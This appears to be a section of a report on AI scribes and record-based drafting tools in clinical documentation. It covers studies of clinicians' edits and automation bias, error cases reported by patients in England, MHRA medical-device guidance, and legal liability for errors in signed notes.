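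Zhou and colleagues conclude that clinicians tend to make drafts more cautious. The evidence for this is weaker than the total counts of hedging terms suggest, because the clinicians' wording was also longer, averaging 5.45 words per section compared with 3.8 in the drafts. The passages that clinicians reworded contained about 29 hedging terms per 1,000 words before editing and 30 after, so most of the increase comes from the additional words. The list of 536 hedging terms also includes "or" and "if", which often express no doubt about a diagnosis. The count may also miss real changes. The most frequent swap was from "likely" to "possibly", which would not change the count if both words are treated as uncertain.

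Clinicians may hedge for reasons that have little to do with the draft's accuracy. In earlier interviews that Zhou and colleagues cite, clinicians described phrases such as "low suspicion" as legal protection. A clinician who adds "possibly" before signing may therefore be correcting an overconfident draft or protecting themselves legally. Either way, the diagnosis stays in the record, where a later model can repeat it.

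*Ambient AI in Primary Care* reports an August 2025 survey of 1,003 British general practitioners, 141 of whom used ambient scribes. Of these users, 32% saw errors often or always, including 14% who reported errors with significant or critical implications. They could report only errors they had noticed. Even so, 55% considered the scribe's notes better than standard ones.

### Automation bias and the cost of checking

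Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a computer produces and stop looking for evidence against it. A fluent draft with the right headings encourages this because it looks finished. Small and colleagues list automation bias as one possible reason errors survived the residents' editing, along with the prompt, the way the tool processed the notes, the model's training data and the design of the study. The bias may also explain why doctors in the patient-message simulation sent flawed drafts unedited, but those doctors had no source to check them against.

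To isolate automation bias, researchers would have to give clinicians drafts containing the same errors, some labeled as a model's work and others as a colleague's. The NYU study hid the origin of the texts, so the errors that remained after the residents' review do not show that they trusted a computer too much. The time limit alone could explain those errors.

Clinicians also have a practical reason not to check everything. A draft saves time only if

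$$W>R+k\,c$$

where W is the time needed to write the summary without a draft, R the time needed to read the draft, k the number of claims the clinician looks up and c the time per claim. Suppose W is 10.7 minutes, one of the logged times from before the Stanford pilot, and reading the draft takes two minutes. The clinicians who labelled statements for the VeriFact study needed about 2.5 minutes for each. At that pace, k has to be below (10.7 − 2) / 2.5, or about 3.5. The clinician can look up three claims and still save a little time. In a draft with 30 claims, that leaves 27 that the clinician accepts on the basis of memory or trust.

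Clinicians can often check a draft note from memory. A doctor who has treated a patient all week knows whether she had surgery on Tuesday, and would look things up faster than the VeriFact reviewers, who had never met the patients. But memory helps much less with facts from earlier encounters, such as a medication list from March or another team's discharge summary. A tool that drafts from the whole record adds many such facts, so it saves the most searching but also requires the most checking. Checking them all may take a clinician longer than writing the note would have.

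Links to sources and warnings on doubtful sentences should make each look-up faster, but there is little evidence yet on whether they do. Showing the data beside the text did not shorten reviews of the chronic disease reports, and the researchers who set warning thresholds for summaries did not test whether clinicians who saw the flags corrected more errors. Small and colleagues did not test the citations Epic added after the NYU study, which point to the notes behind each fact in a draft. The Stanford pilot had no group without links, so it can't show what the links contributed.

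Future doctors may also find it harder to review drafts. University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences* describes a review that warns of deskilling among clinicians who use scribes and of fewer chances to learn clinical reasoning. Residents learn part of that reasoning by deciding what belongs in a note, and a resident who has only edited drafts may be slower to notice what is missing. These are possible effects that would take years to measure.

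### Errors that patients found

In England, some errors in AI-drafted notes have got past the clinician and reached the patient. Healthwatch England, the official watchdog for patients, studied AI scribes after people complained to its local branches about mistakes in their records. It commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026 and collected 44 stories from people who chose to write in. Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) includes several cases in which a patient noticed an error that a professional had missed. One patient, who also worked in health care, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary. Staff eventually corrected it and told the patient it was a typo. Another, who has a communication disability, read the notes in the NHS app and found that they did not reflect what the patient had meant to say.

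More cases reached the press at the end of August. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes a patient who was told of demyelination, a kind of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis, because a scribe had dropped the first word of the test result "null demyelination". Another scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name. A third recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, although the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it. According to Stanciuc, 27 different scribes are in use in the English health service.

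These stories cannot be used to estimate an error rate, because people with a complaint are more likely to write in. Healthwatch considers it unclear whether scribes' notes contain more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians' own. One person reported that a clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones. The stories do show that clinicians sometimes approve drafts with serious errors.

Patients can catch some errors that a hurried clinician would miss. They usually know whether they take Prozac, but they are less likely to know what a scan showed, and they can't easily spot a missing test result that nobody has explained to them. Zhou and colleagues point out that the 21st Century Cures Act has made it easier for patients in the United States to read their notes online. Patients who don't or can't read their notes won't catch errors in them.

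In the Healthwatch poll, 69% of people said they would be more comfortable with a scribe if their clinician clearly committed to checking its work.

### When a drafting tool counts as a medical device

Regulators in Britain test or certify software only if it counts as a medical device. On July 29, 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) explained in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* how this applies to scribes and related tools. A tool is a device if its manufacturer intends it to diagnose, prevent, monitor or treat disease. The MHRA judges this intent from the tool's instructions, labels and advertising.

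| Example in the guidance | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Drafts a discharge summary or letter from the patient record and conversations, for a clinician to review | No |
| Suggests billing or clinical codes for conditions that someone named aloud | No |
| Summarizes the visit and offers "generated insights" with possible diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| Only summarizes the visit, but the manufacturer claims that it guides diagnosis | Yes |
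| Saves transcripts without review and orders follow-up tests by itself | Yes |
| Drafts a report from test results and suggests diagnoses | Yes |

The first row covers most record-based drafting. Such a tool stays outside device regulation as long as it presents existing information and does not derive anything new to influence the clinician's decisions. A tool that wrote its own assessment and plan from the record could easily count as a regulated device. So could one that predicted likely treatments from medical knowledge, as ReinRAG does, if a hospital used it for clinical notes.

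The MHRA does not treat unintended output as a new purpose, so a false statement in a draft, even an invented diagnosis of heart failure, does not by itself change a tool's regulatory status. The MHRA does expect manufacturers to reduce known hazards, including hallucination, through product design before relying on warnings. A general disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" does not exempt a product whose advertising implies that it can be used for diagnosis.

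Devices in class IIa or above need certification from an independent approved body before they go on sale, but ordinary drafting tools don't. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects that similar technologies could fall under different rules because of how companies market them. In one example from the guidance, two scribes with identical functions are classified differently because one manufacturer claims that its product guides treatment.

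American law makes a similar distinction. The 2016 Cures Act excludes software for administrative support from the legal definition of a medical device. It also excludes some software that advises clinicians, provided they can review the basis for the advice and do not have to rely mainly on it. A tool that only summarizes the record for a doctor to check seems to fit these exclusions, but Congress wrote them before language models could draft clinical notes. According to This Week Health's summary, an opinion article in the medical journal JAMA argues that Food and Drug Administration (FDA) safeguards do not clearly cover such models, and that differences between summaries of the same record could influence clinicians' decisions.

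### Who answers for an error

Suppose the doctor of the hypothetical warfarin patient signs the September draft, which lists warfarin as a current drug. A colleague relies on the note and renews the prescription, and the patient bleeds again. In England, several parties might be held responsible for the harm.

The doctor who signs the note is the first person who could be held responsible. Under NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), users remain responsible for reviewing, validating and approving the output before anyone relies on it for care. In a negligence claim, a court would ask whether the doctor had taken reasonable care and, if not, whether the lapse caused the injury. The doctor could argue that a colleague's signed note also listed warfarin. The patient's lawyers could answer that the June discharge summary was in the record, and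 that the doctor could have asked the patient in a few seconds whether she still took the drug. The colleague who renewed the prescription would face similar questions.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that health service organizations may also be liable for claims arising from AI tools, particularly where they have a "non-delegable" duty of care. An organization with such a duty cannot escape it by handing the work to someone else, such as a software supplier. The guidance advises hospitals to limit their financial exposure through contracts that set out the supplier's responsibilities and liability.

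Recovering money from the supplier could be difficult in this case, because the software reproduced a line that a clinician had copied and the supplier could argue that the record was at fault. The hospital would need to know which passages the model received and whether the June summary was among them. The July letter advises hospitals to secure contractual rights to audit suppliers and to manage updates to the AI model. It also tells boards to consider automation bias and to train staff to expect inaccuracies.

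Doctors' organizations consider this division of responsibility unfair. The RCP argues that responsibility falls on individual clinicians and hospital trusts, whereas a regulated system would share it more widely. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, critics object that the MHRA's decision relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products that nobody has trained them to assess. In *AI scribe tools are missing essential non-verbal cues*, Medical Protection, which supports doctors in legal cases, also calls for stronger regulatory guidance.

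The objection has some force because the duty to review has no clear limit. A clinician who checks only three of a draft's 30 claims has in some sense reviewed it, while one who spends an hour on it loses all the time the draft was meant to save. Healthwatch has asked regulators for consistent standards on clinicians' duty to check summaries, including how to do it, and for clarity on who is liable for mistakes. A standard could, for instance, require clinicians to confirm current medicines and allergies with the patient at every visit, which takes little time and would have prevented the warfarin error.

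Regulation may still change. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published on September 10, reports that patients and the public want human oversight and clear accountability, and one of its three chapters covers responsibility across the health system. Ministers accepted all of the commission's recommendations on October 6, according to the MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). Their acceptance does not in itself change the law of negligence or the July guidance, so for now clinicians have the same responsibility as before for the notes they sign.
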